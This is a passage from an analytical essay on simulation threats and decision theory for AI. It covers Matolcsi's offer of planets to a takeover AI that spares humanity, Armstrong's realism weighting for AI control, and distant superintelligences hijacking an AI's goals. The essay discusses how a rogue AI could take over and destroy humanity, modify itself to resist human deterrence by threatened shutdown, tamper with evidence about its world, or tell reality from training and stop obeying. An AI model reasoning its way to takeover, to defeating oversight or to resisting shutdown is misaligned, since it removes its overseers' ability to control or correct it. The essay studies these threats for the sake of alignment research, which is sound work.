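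By contrast, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, the standard example of a pointless goal in writing on AI risk, may not count simulated paperclips as paperclips. It can then reason that it is either in base reality, where destroying humanity helps, or in a simulation, where nothing it does changes the number of paperclips. Such an AI has δ = 0 even though nobody designed it to, so Nelson's threat does not work on it. The plan works best against an AI with a limited goal that a simulation can satisfy.

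### An AI that makes itself deaf

A rogue AI could also modify itself, before it first observes the outside world, so that it cannot understand simulation threats. Anyone who simulates it later will find that it was already unable to understand their threats. But this is risky, because the simulators may have decided to switch off uncooperative AIs whether or not they can understand the threat.

One commenter worked out when it pays. Let P_b be the AI's chance of finishing its computation if it converts the Earth, P_g its chance if it spares the Earth, and P_n the probability it gives to not being in a simulation. A deaf AI converts the Earth and succeeds only if it is in base reality, so its chance is P_b·P_n. An AI that listens spares the Earth and has a chance of P_g either way. Deafness pays when

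P_b·P_n > P_g

If converting the Earth raises the chance of success from 90% to 99%, the AI should make itself deaf only if it is more than about 91% sure that it is not simulated. If the odds are even, as in the payoff table, deafness would cut its chance of success from 90% to just under 50%.

These figures assume that the simulators will switch off a deaf AI. They gain nothing from that AI by doing so, because it could not have responded. They would do it only to discourage other AIs from making themselves deaf, so they face the usual problem of making the threat credible.

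A designer who gives an AI an absolute discount of zero does much the same thing in advance. The AI can still understand the threat, but the threat cannot affect what the AI does. For an AI that cares about events in its own world even if that world is simulated, the inequality suggests that this can be a bad choice by its original values.

### More influence in base reality

Even an agent that discounts nothing may behave as if it were in base reality, because it can achieve more there. Suppose a paperclip-making AI could take over a billion planets if it is real. A threatener demands half of them and promises that, if the AI is simulated and complies, it will receive one planet's worth of whatever it values. By complying, the AI loses 500 million planets if it is real and gains the equivalent of one if it is simulated. It should therefore refuse until there are 500 million simulations for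 every original.

This defense protects the AI from large demands but not from small ones. If the threatener asks for one planet and offers ten, the AI should accept even if it is almost ten times as likely to be real as simulated. The defense also requires the AI's goals to be roughly linear, meaning that a billion planets are worth a billion times as much as one. An AI that mainly wants to survive gains little from owning a galaxy. It has about as much to lose in a simulation as in base reality, so it is easier to threaten.

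Matolcsi considers the same reasoning as advice for humans, who might also be in a simulation. He is amused that it reverses Pascal's wager. A creator is very likely, but people have far more to win or lose if there is none, so they should live as if there were none. He does not quite accept this advice, because the simulators' universe could be so much larger than ours that a tiny slice of it, given as a reward, would be worth more than everything we can see. Whether an agent has more influence in base reality thus depends on what a simulator might give it, which the agent has no good way to estimate from inside.

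### Ten planets for a cooperative AI

Matolcsi proposes a reward instead of Nelson's threat. If humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe, he wants his descendants to use some of their resources to simulate societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations have to fool an AI that is just clever enough to take over its world but has not yet built much cleverer successors. When such an AI takes over, the simulators watch what it does.

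To earn the reward, the AI must prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival, leave the humans alone, and modify itself so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, all before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. Matolcsi would reduce the reward in proportion to the number of people killed in the takeover, and give up to ten more planets for improvements to the Earth that its inhabitants don't object to. An AI that keeps only some humans alive would still get two planets. An AI that harms the humans isn't punished, but gets at best a server to run on.

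Consider a paperclip-making AI that gives probability p to being in such a simulation. Sparing the Earth costs it one planet if it is real and earns it ten if it is not, so it should cooperate when

10p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/11, or about 9%

Even a few simulations per civilization could mean that most AIs in this position are simulated. If half of all civilizations align their AI and each of those runs two simulations, two out of three AIs in this position would be simulated.

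One planet may be too small an offer, however. An AI that leaves the Earth habitable might need longer to build the industry it wants for settling space, and distant galaxies keep moving out of reach in the meantime. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in a hundred million of the reachable universe. With around 4 × 10²² stars within reach, that could be hundreds of trillions of stars, and ten planets would be far too little. He replies that the simulators can see how much an AI minds the delay and offer it more than enough to make up for it. He thinks enough people would contribute, since the total is still a tiny fraction of what they would own.

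### Soares's replies

Nate Soares, who had earlier written a post arguing that decision theory will not make a hostile AI treat humanity well, raised several objections, including that the simulations are unnecessary. An AI that cares about the whole universe doesn't care how many copies of it exist. It values a million simulations that each give it ten planets as much as one that gives it ten million. The real offer is that surviving civilizations will compensate AIs elsewhere for sparing civilizations that would otherwise not survive, and this offer can be made without fooling an AI. Matolcsi largely agreed about ideally rational AIs but still wanted to run many simulations, because the first AI to take over might reason more like a human and be swayed by the high probability of being in one.

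Soares regarded the plan as a threat when applied to an AI that cares about its own experiences in each copy, and said a sane AI would ignore it. This seems wrong about the offer of ten planets, since an AI that turns it down suffers no punishment, but the objection is harder to dismiss for another part of the plan. Matolcsi suggests that if a simulated AI cares only about survival, the simulators should guarantee its survival if it hands power to an aligned successor, give it a 50% chance if it merely spares humanity, and give it at most 25% if it harms people. From the AI's point of view, the simulators have introduced a large risk of death to change what it does. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, added that other civilizations could put the same pressure on the same AI, so humanity should not expect to gain much from it.

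Soares also doubted that the survivors would have enough to trade. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history splits into branches, and an AI might care about paperclips in all of them in proportion to each branch's weight. If humanity was 75 lucky coin flips away from success, the surviving branches have about 2⁻⁷⁵ of the total weight. By trading everything in their universe, the survivors could then get roughly one star in the branches where humanity lost. Matolcsi and Greenblatt answered that small accidents can have large effects over the years, including on who is born. If a single researcher's career reduces the danger by even one part in ten billion, very few coin flips could change the odds by far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Soares agreed that 75 flips would very likely be enough if they began fifty years earlier. He had meant the number as the point at which the survivors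 could no longer get a star, not as an estimate of humanity's chances.

Another objection was that the survivors do not know whether the AI in another branch wanted paperclips or giant gold obelisks, so they may waste resources simulating AIs that never existed. A critic of Nelson's plan had made a similar point by listing computations that a rogue AI might want to finish, such as the digits of pi. But a real AI has no better idea than the simulators of which AIs are likely to exist. Its own goal and its maker's name may surprise it, but they would be equally surprising in a real or a simulated world, so they give it no evidence about which one it is in. Soares conceded this point to Matolcsi after a private discussion.

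Soares ended up with a simpler picture, in which aliens buy the defeated humans. The aliens could introduce themselves, buy the humans for one star and give them a second, rather than hide behind a simulation and pay the AI two stars for giving one to its makers. Soares accepted that some aliens might do this because they had hoped for the same treatment. He expected others to have stranger motives, and so thought humanity's future was more likely to be weird than nice.

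The survivors might also decide not to give up the ten planets, since the danger to them will have passed by the time anyone can run the simulations, and the planets could support a great many happy people. Matolcsi wanted to commit now for this reason. One commenter compared this to a child's promise to spend all his future money on comic books, which the adult will ignore. Matolcsi thought an adult might well keep the promise if it involved only one hundred-millionth of his money. He eventually settled for promising to support the plan if no serious new objection turned up.

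### Rewards and penalties outside the simulation

An absolute discount (δ = 0) does not change the paperclip-making AI's decision. It still cooperates when p is above 1/11, because the ten planets are in the real universe. In the formula V = V_outside + δ·V_inside, they belong to V_outside even though the AI earns them by what it does inside a simulation. The discount depends on where an outcome happens, not where the agent makes its choice.

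Penalties can work in the same way. Suppose the bank clerk cares only about base reality, and the criminal says he will burn down a real hospital if the simulated clerks refuse to wire the money. She and her copies will all decide alike, so she must choose between losing the money and losing the hospital. Her discount on simulated harms doesn't apply, because the hospital is real. The number of copies no longer matters either, since he can burn down the hospital only once.

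*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* relies on this kind of influence. Its agents value only what happens in reality, but they still cooperate because of what others will see them do in simulations. This works only if they are unsure whether they are in a simulation. If the two agents watch one ordinary simulation of their game before playing, they know that they are real and that nobody is watching them, so both defect. In the recursive version, every simulation contains another unless the attempt to start it fails. If each attempt has, for example, a 1% chance of failing, there are on average 99 simulations for each real game. An agent that defects then has only about a 1% chance of being in the real game, where defecting benefits it.

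A discount does increase the resources a threatener needs. Adding another simulated victim takes only a little more computing time, while rewarding another cooperative AI takes ten more planets. If simulated harms get no weight (δ = 0), the threatener has to use rewards and penalties that consume real resources, and loses the advantage of using simulated victims.

If the designer extended the discount to anything in base reality that depends on events in a simulation, the clerk would ignore a burning hospital because of the criminal's reason for setting fire to it. An AI with this rule would also have trouble with ordinary engineering. If a company tests heart pump software in a simulation, whether real patients live may depend on the result.

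The discount has another drawback if the AI turns out to be misaligned. At a weight of 0.001, the humans in Nelson's plan could still deter the agent in the payoff table by running 546 simulations for each original. At a weight of zero, no number would be enough, because the agent would not care about being switched off in a simulation. An absolute discount installed to protect an AI from extortion therefore also protects it from this kind of human deterrence. This may not be a great loss, given the doubts about Nelson's plan, and Matolcsi's payments would still work. A relative rule would preserve the deterrent but leave the AI as vulnerable as Dave to anyone else who could run the simulations.

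## Stuart Armstrong's weighting of worlds by realism

Seven years after his post about the boxed AI, Armstrong described how to build an agent that would mostly disregard the possibility of being in a simulation. The design appears in "Acausal trade: trade barriers" (June 2, 2017), one of eight posts in his series *Acausal trade*. The agent multiplies its utility in each possible world by a number for how realistic that world is. This works much like an absolute rule, since the agent's own world loses weight if it is a simulation, or at least a crude one.

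### The trade Armstrong wanted to prevent

Many of Armstrong's ideas for controlling AI systems require the systems to be antagonistic to each other, so he looked for a way to stop them from cooperating at a distance. In an earlier post, *Acausal trade barriers*, he imagines two AIs that have no contact. Clippy, which values only paperclips, can make either one paperclip or ten staples. Stapley, which values only staples, can make either one staple or ten paperclips. They reason identically, so each expects the other to choose as it does. Both therefore make the other's items, and each gets ten of the items it values instead of one.

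To break the arrangement, Armstrong brings in an event X that turns Clippy on, such as a button press that almost never fails. He then replaces Clippy's utility p with

p′ = p − E(p | ¬X)

The subtracted term is the expected number of paperclips if the button had failed. Stapley cannot tell whether Clippy exists, so it would make the ten paperclips anyway, and cooperation is now worth 10 − 10 = 0 to Clippy. If each AI makes its own item, there would be no paperclips without Clippy, so p′ is 1 − 0 = 1. Once Stapley's utility is changed in the same way, both AIs stop trading.

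The method fails if somebody is simulating Clippy. The simulators can see whether Clippy started, and if they give it ten paperclips for obedience, they would have given it none had the button failed. The subtracted term is therefore zero, and all ten paperclips count. Armstrong worries about an agent in base reality that cannot rule out being simulated, because it will serve the wishes of possible simulators who have no contact with its world. He doesn't mind a simulated agent taking its simulators' wishes into account. Elsewhere in the series, he argues that an agent gains nothing from a deal with agents that might have existed in its place, but he concedes that it may gain if it could be a simulation run to negotiate that deal.

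### A goal that counts only in a realistic universe

Armstrong first adds physical conditions to the agent's goal. If the goal is human flourishing, the agent should value flourishing only in a universe that roughly follows the known laws of physics, will last for at least some number of trillions of years, and restricts how fast information can move and how causality works. In any other universe, the agent's utility is the same whatever it does.

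This definition does not mention simulations. Armstrong does not want to exclude a simulation detailed enough to qualify, because he thinks it would be indistinguishable from the real world and the people in it would be real moral subjects. The definition does exclude simulations that take shortcuts. The boxed AI's copies of Dave live in a world that contains little more than a room and ends when the AI has finished with them. That world fails the test even though Dave can't see anything wrong with it, because the test is about what the world is like and he has seen only a small part of it.

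Relying on known physics is itself risky. An AI built on the physics of 1890 might have decided that nothing matters in a universe containing radium, which gives off heat for centuries without burning fuel. The word "roughly" allows for such surprises, but somebody has to decide how closely a universe must match known physics.

The cutoff also makes the agent ignore evidence. Armstrong's example is the voice of God booming from every electron. Suppose the agent hears it and becomes 99.9999% sure that it lives in a universe where someone can suspend the laws of physics. Nothing it does there affects its utility, so that possibility has no effect on which action it chooses. The agent picks whatever works best in the remaining 0.0001%, where the voice is an extraordinarily unlikely quantum fluke. This protects it from location threats by anyone who works miracles, but it also means that a hospital's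 AI would carry on with its usual work if the voice told it that the building was on fire.

### Replacing the cutoff with a factor

Armstrong did not want the agent to be that incompetent in strange worlds, so he replaced the cutoff with a sliding scale. The agent maximizes

U × r(w)

where r(w), the realism weight, is close to 1 for a very plausible world w and much lower for one that is miraculous or clearly simulated.

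Suppose a hospital's AI considers only two possible worlds and thinks it is probably in the simulated one. It can treat its patients, which is worth 100 in the realistic world and nothing in the simulated one, or obey the simulators, which is worth nothing in the realistic world and 100 in the simulated one.

| | Realistic world | Simulated world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| r(w) | 1 | 0.0001 |
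| Probability × r(w) | 0.01 | 0.000099 |
| The same, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.9902 | 0.0098 |

Without r, treating patients has an expected value of 1 and obeying has 99, so the AI obeys. With r, treating is still worth 1 but obeying is worth only 0.0099. A second AI has no realism weight but starts with the probabilities in the last row, so treating is worth 99.02 and obeying 0.98. Treating is worth 101 times as much as obeying both for this AI and for the first AI with r, so the two behave identically.

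The same is true for any number of worlds. Write P(w) for the probability of world w, Z for the sum of P(w)·r(w) over all worlds, and P′(w) for P(w)·r(w)/Z. For any action a,

Σ P(w)·r(w)·U(a,w) = Z · Σ P′(w)·U(a,w)

Z is the same for every action, so it cannot change which action is best. An agent that cares less about simulated worlds therefore makes the same choices as one that considers them less likely.

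The equivalence also shows that a cutoff is flawed, because setting r to zero amounts to assigning a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. With r at 0.0001, the hospital's AI initially acts as if the odds against a simulation were 101 to 1. If it then hears a voice that is a million times more likely in the simulated world, it acts as if the odds were 9,900 to 1 in favor, and it takes the fire warning seriously. A location threat usually comes without such evidence, because the threatener needs the simulated targets to see exactly what the real one sees.

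### Conditions on r

Armstrong says the equivalence holds only if the agent cannot change r(w) through its own actions. A prior probability is fixed before the agent acts, but a realism score might not be. If a world has a utility of 100 and a realism of 0.5, the product is 50. An agent that gave up 10 units of utility to hide anomalies and raise the realism to 0.9 would get 90 × 0.9 = 81, so it would have a reason to tamper with the evidence.

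Other parties could exploit this too. If a visible miracle lowers r, a simulator can threaten to perform one, and the agent has a reason to give in to prevent it. The requirement of a long future seems especially vulnerable, because whoever runs a simulation decides when to end it. A designer could avoid these problems by making r depend only on facts settled before the agent acts, but later miracles would then have no effect on r.

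Armstrong adds that the realistic worlds should together have a much higher probability than all the simulated ones, and that generic events should not change the ratio much. A fixed r guarantees neither, for the same reason that a fixed δ fails against enough simulations. With r at 0.0001, about 10,000 simulated worlds for each original would together match the original's weight, and news that computer chips had become much cheaper might be enough to make the simulated worlds outweigh the originals. To meet Armstrong's requirements, the designer has to limit the weight of the simulated worlds as a group.

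### Why Armstrong wants a bounded utility

A small weight offers little protection against a large enough promise. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger offers a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it dominates the calculation. A simulator could do this to the hospital's AI by promising a trillion units of utility, since 0.0098 times a trillion is still almost ten billion. Armstrong therefore recommends a utility with an upper bound, set so that getting within 10% of it is fairly easy.

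The defense depends on both the upper bound on utility and how much the AI can achieve by ordinary work. Suppose the maximum is 1 and the AI can reach 0.9 by ordinary work in the realistic world. If it obeys a simulator that tells it to abandon all that work, it loses 0.9 × 0.9902, or about 0.89, and gains at most 0.0098, so it refuses whatever the simulator promises. But if ordinary work could achieve only a millionth of the maximum, the AI would risk about 0.000001 for a possible gain of 0.0098, and it would obey. To protect against threats, the utility also needs a lower bound. Otherwise the simulator can threaten unlimited torture instead of promising unlimited rewards.

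The bound has a drawback that Armstrong does not discuss. An agent that easily gets close to its maximum utility has little use for additional resources. If giving away half of its planets lowers its utility from 0.995 to 0.990, the weighted loss is about 0.005, and a promised gain of 0.0098 is enough to make it give them up. The paperclip maker with a billion planets did not have this problem, because its goals were linear. A bound protects the agent's most important goals from simulators, but they may still be able to persuade it to give up most of its property.

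Armstrong admits that every solution has a drawback. Any solution must stop the agent from acting as if it were in a simulation, so people lose something if they are in one. In the two-world example, the AI started out 99% sure that it was simulated, so by those original probabilities it gives up an expected 99 units to get 1.

### A distant superintelligence that simulates many AIs

An agent might serve a simulator without being offered anything. Yudkowsky's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (2016) considers an AI that tries to do what its programmers really want and identifies them as whatever causes the keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence could simulate a great many AIs that this AI cannot distinguish from itself. The AI would then conclude that it is probably one of the simulations and that its keystrokes probably come from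 the superintelligence, so it would start to do what the superintelligence wants.

The damage comes from the AI's own reasoning about what a distant superintelligence would do, so the superintelligence does not have to send a message or even exist. Yudkowsky expects the attack to work by default under three conditions. The AI must reason about the causes of what it observes, and its goals must depend on its beliefs about those causes. It must also expect distant superintelligences to care about what happens in our part of the universe and to see a logical connection between their choices and its predictions of them. If the attack works, the superintelligence gains control of everything the AI would have controlled, while using far fewer resources to run the simulations.

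A realism weight helps here because it applies to the whole hypothesis that the AI is simulated, including who is typing. If the superintelligence's simulations use little computation, the AI gives them little weight and keeps working for its human programmers. But a simulation that reproduces physics faithfully and runs long enough gets an r near 1. Armstrong's design does not protect against a simulator that runs one, and he did not intend it to, because he regards the people in such a simulation as real moral subjects.

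The weight reduces the influence a simulator gets for each unit of computing, which is roughly r/k for a simulation that takes an amount of computing k. A shortcut that takes a billionth of the computing of a faithful simulation, and has an r of 0.0001, still gives the simulator 100,000 times as much influence per unit of computing. The shortcut becomes the worse option only if its r is below one in a billion. More generally, r has to fall at least as fast as the computing does for faithful simulations to be the best option. Even those may not be worth running, because simulating an entire universe in detail for trillions of years presumably takes more resources than the universe contains, and the simulator would gain control over only part of one. The exception is a simulator with a far larger universe to draw on.

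A faithful simulation also restricts what the simulating superintelligence can do. It cannot type the keystrokes itself without interfering in the simulated physics, so the AI's programmers in that world are simulated humans. It could still choose to simulate worlds in which those humans happen to share its goals, but that is a less direct way to take control.

Yudkowsky advised keeping most AIs from thinking about distant superintelligences at all. In the discussion on Arbital, a website that also hosts the article, Paul Christiano called this futile for a sophisticated AI, since humans can imagine such scenarios. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom Yudkowsky credited with noticing the problem, preferred to treat it as a failure of learning. He argued that an AI that has wrongly predicted a hundred times that it is in a simulation should learn to stop predicting it. Yudkowsky asked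 whether the belief was an error at all. He argued that simulating a young AI takes very few resources, so if the AI correctly predicts that superintelligences will run a million simulations, they have reason to run them, and a process that removes only false beliefs will not remove this one.

Armstrong's weight does not have this weakness, because r does not depend on whether the million simulations exist. The AI can believe in all of them and still act mainly for the sake of the realistic world. Christiano thought that calling such beliefs true or false already assumed too much philosophy. He considered it a mistake for an AI to treat itself as equally likely to be any of the observers in its situation.

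### Weighting worlds by the length of their description

One alternative to that assumption, called UDASSA (for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption"), gives more weight to observers who are easier to describe. The idea goes back to the computer engineer Wei Dai. The programmer Hal Finney presented it in *UD + ASSA* (2005) as his favorite theory of a reality in which everything possible exists.

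The universal distribution starts with a computer that can run any program. Feed it a random string of zeros and ones as a program, and there is some chance that it will print a given pattern. A pattern that a short program can produce is more likely to appear, because a random string is more likely to begin with a short program than a long one. If the shortest program that prints the pattern is K bits long, the pattern's weight is roughly

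(1/2)^K

Each extra bit halves the weight, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a thousand. The absolute self-selection assumption applies these weights to moments of experience. It says that a person should think of the present moment as a random draw from all such moments, with those of greater weight more likely to be drawn. In Finney's *Summary of UDASSA*, the programs that matter most for people like us have one part that generates a universe and a second that picks out an observer in it.

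For a simulated observer, the second part may have to be longer, because it must specify where the right computer is in the outer universe and how to read a mind from the computer's memory. If this takes 20 bits more than pointing to a flesh-and-blood person, each simulated copy of Dave has about a millionth of the original's weight. The discount then follows from the length of the description, so nobody has to choose it. However, a simulator might shorten the description by putting the computer somewhere easy to specify.

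People who accept the theory disagree about how to weigh multiple copies. Finney holds that more copies of an observer have more total weight. On that view, a million simulated Daves at 20 extra bits each would together weigh about 95% as much as the original, and the threatener could make up the difference by running a few more. But a reader of Wei Dai's *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"* pointed out that a description also has to specify which copy it refers to. Picking out one of N copies takes about log₂ N additional bits, which divides the weight of each by N. A million copies would then weigh no more in total than a single one. In the story of the aliens, a defense against unlimited hostages needed a weight that falls as fast as 1/N, as this one does.

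Dai had given up the theory by 2007, partly because of a thought experiment. A mad scientist uploads you into a computer and rolls a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 more copies of you. You and any copies must then guess whether it landed on 0, and he will support your family if the guess is right. There are 91 of you if the die lands on 0, and one of you for each of the other nine results, so by the self-selection assumption you should be 91% sure that it landed on 0. Dai would still guess that it didn't, because that guess gets his family the money in nine cases out of ten, and the number of copies makes no difference to them. A commenter replied that 91% may still be the correct probability, if you account for your family being paid once per universe and not once per copy.

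An AI that cares only about the patients of a real hospital can refuse a location threat no matter how sure it is that it is a copy, just as Dai bets against the 0.

Dai's other objections concern the distribution itself. A program's length depends on which universal computer runs it, and there are infinitely many to choose from. Changing the computer could add or remove the 20 bits that separated the simulated Daves from the real one, and Dai saw nothing that would make one computer the right choice. The distribution also leaves out anything that no program can produce, so Dai feared that an AI built on it could never believe in such things, whatever evidence it saw. He concluded that the weights can instead express how much an agent cares about different outcomes. They would then be like Armstrong's r(w), except that a formula would set them rather than the designer's judgment about realism.

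The formula may also restore the simulators' influence. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* concerns an AI that predicts its observations with the universal distribution, a method devised by the mathematician Solomonoff. Many short programs generate universes, and intelligent beings in some of those universes could run simulations designed to influence the AI's predictions. The shortest program that produces the AI's observations might even be one that generates a simple universe containing simulators. Matolcsi, who proposed the ten planets, argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the worry does not depend on the universal distribution. The argument remains disputed. The blogger nostalgebraist wrote in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* that it had never made sense to him, while Cole Wyeth gives it some credence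 in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) but has many reservations.

### Simulated hostages in a realistic world

Armstrong's weight applies to the world the agent is in and does not discount simulations that run inside that world, so it is no defense against a hostage threat. The aliens' spheres are on an ordinary planet with ordinary physics, where r is close to 1. Fred's total for that world includes the trillion tortured copies, and multiplying the total by r leaves them at almost full weight.

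A lower r would not help him either. If the arrival of the spheres were strange enough to reduce the realism of Fred's world to 0.001, the cost of surrender would be 0.001·10¹⁰·d and the cost of refusal 0.001·10¹²·h. Both have shrunk by the same factor, so he makes the same choice as before. A realism weight changes decisions only when the agent is unsure which world it is in. An agent that needs protection from both kinds of threat would have to combine the two discounts:

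V = r(w) · (V_outside + δ·V_inside)

Here "inside" refers to simulations run within w, as it does under a relative rule. Armstrong's proposal sets r(w) and leaves δ at 1, which fits his view that people in a detailed enough simulation are real moral subjects.

His bound on utility gives some protection against hostage threats, because a lower limit caps the total weighted harm. But suppose the limit is −1, the torture would bring the total down to −1, and ten billion deaths would bring it only to −0.9. Fred would still do better by surrendering.

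## If our own world is a simulation

Dave had reason to wonder whether he was simulated, because an AI told him it was about to copy him. But someone might be simulating all of human history for reasons unrelated to threats. An agent with an absolute rule of discounting harms inside simulations would then discount harm to everyone it had ever met. How much this matters depends partly on how likely such a simulation is.

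### Bostrom's three possibilities

The usual reason for taking the idea seriously is Bostrom's simulation argument, published in 2003. It concludes that at least one of three statements is true:

- Humanity will very likely go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, with the technology to run convincing simulations of its ancestors.
- Posthuman civilizations are extremely unlikely to run many such simulations.
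- We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The argument works by counting people. Suppose a fraction f of civilizations like ours end up simulating their own history, and each of these runs N simulations with about as many people as the original. The simulated share of all such people is then

fN / (fN + 1)

If one civilization in a million acquires the technology to simulate histories and runs a billion simulations, there are 1,000 simulated histories for every original, so the simulated share is 99.9%. The share stays small only if almost no civilization acquires the technology or almost none uses it. Bostrom thinks someone who cannot tell which group she belongs to should take the simulated share as her probability of being simulated. Elga reasoned in much the same way about Dr. Evil and his duplicate.

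The argument does not show which of the three statements is true. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) assigns the third a "substantial probability" but avoids giving a number. Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* puts the chances that we live in a simulation at about 50–50.

One objection is that the argument undermines itself. Everything we know about computers comes from inside our world, so if that world is a simulation, what we know may not apply to the world outside. Bostrom replies that if we are simulated, the third statement is true anyway, and if we are not, we can trust the evidence. This answers the objection, but a simulated agent would still know very little about its simulators. Another objection is that we may be living before any simulations have been run. Bostrom answers that simulated people could say the same, and nearly everyone who said it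 would be wrong.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raises a harder objection in *On whether we're living in a simulation*. Our descendants' computers have to fit inside our universe, so the universes they simulate will presumably be smaller than ours. By the same reasoning, anyone simulating us lives in a universe larger than the one we see, and is not our descendant. Aaronson thinks the simulation argument should have started from probabilities for every position in a chain of simulations within simulations, and he doesn't know what those would be. He grants that the argument can avoid this objection if our universe is a low-resolution approximation with no detail in the distant galaxies, though he finds such escapes confusing. Bostrom relies on this escape and expects simulators to compute only what their subjects notice, as a video game draws only what the player can see.

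### Attempts to rule it out with physics

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculated how much energy a simulation would take if the simulators' universe had the same physics as ours. He considered three cases:

- Simulating the visible universe down to the Planck length, the smallest scale in current physics, would take more energy than the universe contains.
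- Simulating only the Earth in that detail would mean converting a whole cluster of stars into energy to store the starting data, and spending roughly as much again at every time step.
- A coarser Earth needs far less to get started, about what the Sun radiates in two minutes. But a computer made from a black hole, the fastest that physics seems to allow, would need geologically long times to simulate a single second.

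High-energy neutrinos set the resolution in the third case. These particles pass through the Earth and occasionally leave a trace in a detector in the Antarctic ice. Vazza reasons that a simulation has to be fine enough to model their passage through the planet.

Bostrom replies that this misses the point, because simulators could invent the detector's readings. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on the article in the same journal. In an essay about it, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they explain that a simulation needs to reproduce only people's experience. Vazza had anticipated this. He accepted that physics puts no obvious limit on simulating a single brain, but thought that a world shared by many people would soon require a detailed Earth once they began doing experiments. Edge and Brown call this an assertion, and they seem to be right. Vazza himself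 allows in a footnote that simulators could feed astronomers fake data with a modest amount of extra computing. Presumably they could fake neutrino detections too. It is still unclear how a program could keep billions of faked observations consistent.

In April 2026, Vazza stood by his result on social media and joked that the two sides could go on telling each other "you miss the point" forever (Vazza 2026). His article is more modest than its title about simulators whose physics differs from ours. When he varied the constants of nature at random, he found combinations that would make a coarse simulation of the Earth possible, though they differ from ours by orders of magnitude. He also thinks nobody can test whether a universe with entirely different laws is simulating us.

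Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, claim that no computer, however powerful, could simulate our universe. They start from Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system capable of expressing arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They treat a theory of quantum gravity as such a system and conclude that there are physical facts no algorithm can derive. Since a simulation is an algorithm, they argue, our universe can't be a simulation.

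Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, answers this argument with the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary starting pattern will ever settle down, yet a laptop can run the game one step at a time. A computer likewise need not prove everything about a universe to run it. The argument would work only if getting from one moment to the next in nature required solving an undecidable problem, and Redden sees no evidence that it does. Aaronson adds that even uncomputable physics would not prove that we are outside a simulation, since the simulators' physics might be uncomputable too.

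Redden's reply looks decisive against the argument from Gödel. Wolpert (2025), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, goes further and proves that a universe can contain a computer that simulates that same universe, if a computer can calculate the universe's physics and the universe can contain a computer able to run any program. The proof shows that this is mathematically possible, but nobody has shown that such a machine could be built in our universe.

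The dispute has limited bearing on location threats. To frighten Dave, a threatener needs to simulate only one brain and one room, a case that Vazza exempts. If the target is an AI, the threatener needs only a copy of its program and believable inputs. So even if physics showed that the Earth is real, an AI might still be unsure whether it is on the Earth.

### Looking for evidence from inside

*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, includes traces of a simulation, such as rounding errors in the laws of physics or the limits of a computational grid. Bostrom doubts that superintelligent simulators would leave such traces, because they could avoid anomalies or edit the memory of anyone who saw one.

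Soares, who criticized the plan to pay AIs ten planets, is more confident that a superintelligence could recognize reality. Responding to proposals to keep an AI obedient by leaving it unsure whether it is still in training, he argues that reality is the first place the AI would encounter that is large enough to explain where it and its makers came from. It is also the first with far more computing power than the AI itself, and the AI can check this by experiment. Bostrom and Soares can both be right, because Soares has in mind human operators trying to deceive something cleverer than they are, while Bostrom's simulators are at least as clever as anyone they simulate.

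Soares also suggests asking to what degree we are simulated, rather than whether we are. The same physics might run on computers in many places and also exist in its own right. The video game Minecraft probably has more complicated rules than our universe, so a world like that presumably occurs mostly inside simulations, while a universe with very simple laws may occur mostly on its own. Soares guesses that we are simulated only to a low degree, but admits that this whole line of thought may be confused. Like UDASSA, this reasoning gives more weight to whatever has a shorter description.

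If Soares is right, an AI's choice takes effect in every instance of its world at once. The probability that our world is simulated, s, then becomes the share of those instances that are simulated. Discovering a million simulations of the Earth might raise s only slightly, if each had a long description and therefore little weight. On Bostrom's way of counting, the same discovery would make the AI almost certain that it was simulated.

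### Ordinary choices under an absolute rule

An AI with an absolute rule values an option at

(1 − s)·U_base + s·δ·U_sim

where U_base is what the option achieves if our world is base reality and U_sim is what it achieves if our world is simulated. Suppose a hospital's AI can save either 100 patients or 60, and the numbers are the same in both cases. At s = 0.9 and δ = 0, the options are worth 10 and 6. The AI saves the 100, as it would if it had never heard of simulations.

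This holds generally. For two options a and b, the difference in value is

(1 − s)·[U_base(a) − U_base(b)] + s·δ·[U_sim(a) − U_sim(b)]

If a is better in both cases, both brackets are positive, and so is the sum for any s below 1. Bostrom similarly advises people to do, to a first approximation, what they would do anyway, such as brushing their teeth.

The discount matters when the two terms rank the options differently. The obvious example is a simulation that ends early. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2024) imagines one that contains only you and your immediate surroundings, began five minutes ago and will end in five minutes. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) summarizes the economist Robin Hanson's argument that people who might be simulated should live more for today, try to be more entertaining and care less about others. Bostrom finds Hanson's considerations weak but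 possibly sound.

Suppose an AI can either build a sea wall that would save 1,000 people later this century or send food that would save 300 people this year. The AI thinks there is an 80% chance that the world is a simulation that will end in ten years.

| Rule | Value of the sea wall | Value of the food | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | 200 | 300 | Food |
| Absolute, δ = 0 | 200 | 60 | Sea wall |

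The absolute rule keeps the AI working for the long term, which is probably what its designers want. But if the world ends in ten years, 300 people will have died for a wall that never saved anyone.

### An AI that is almost certain it is simulated

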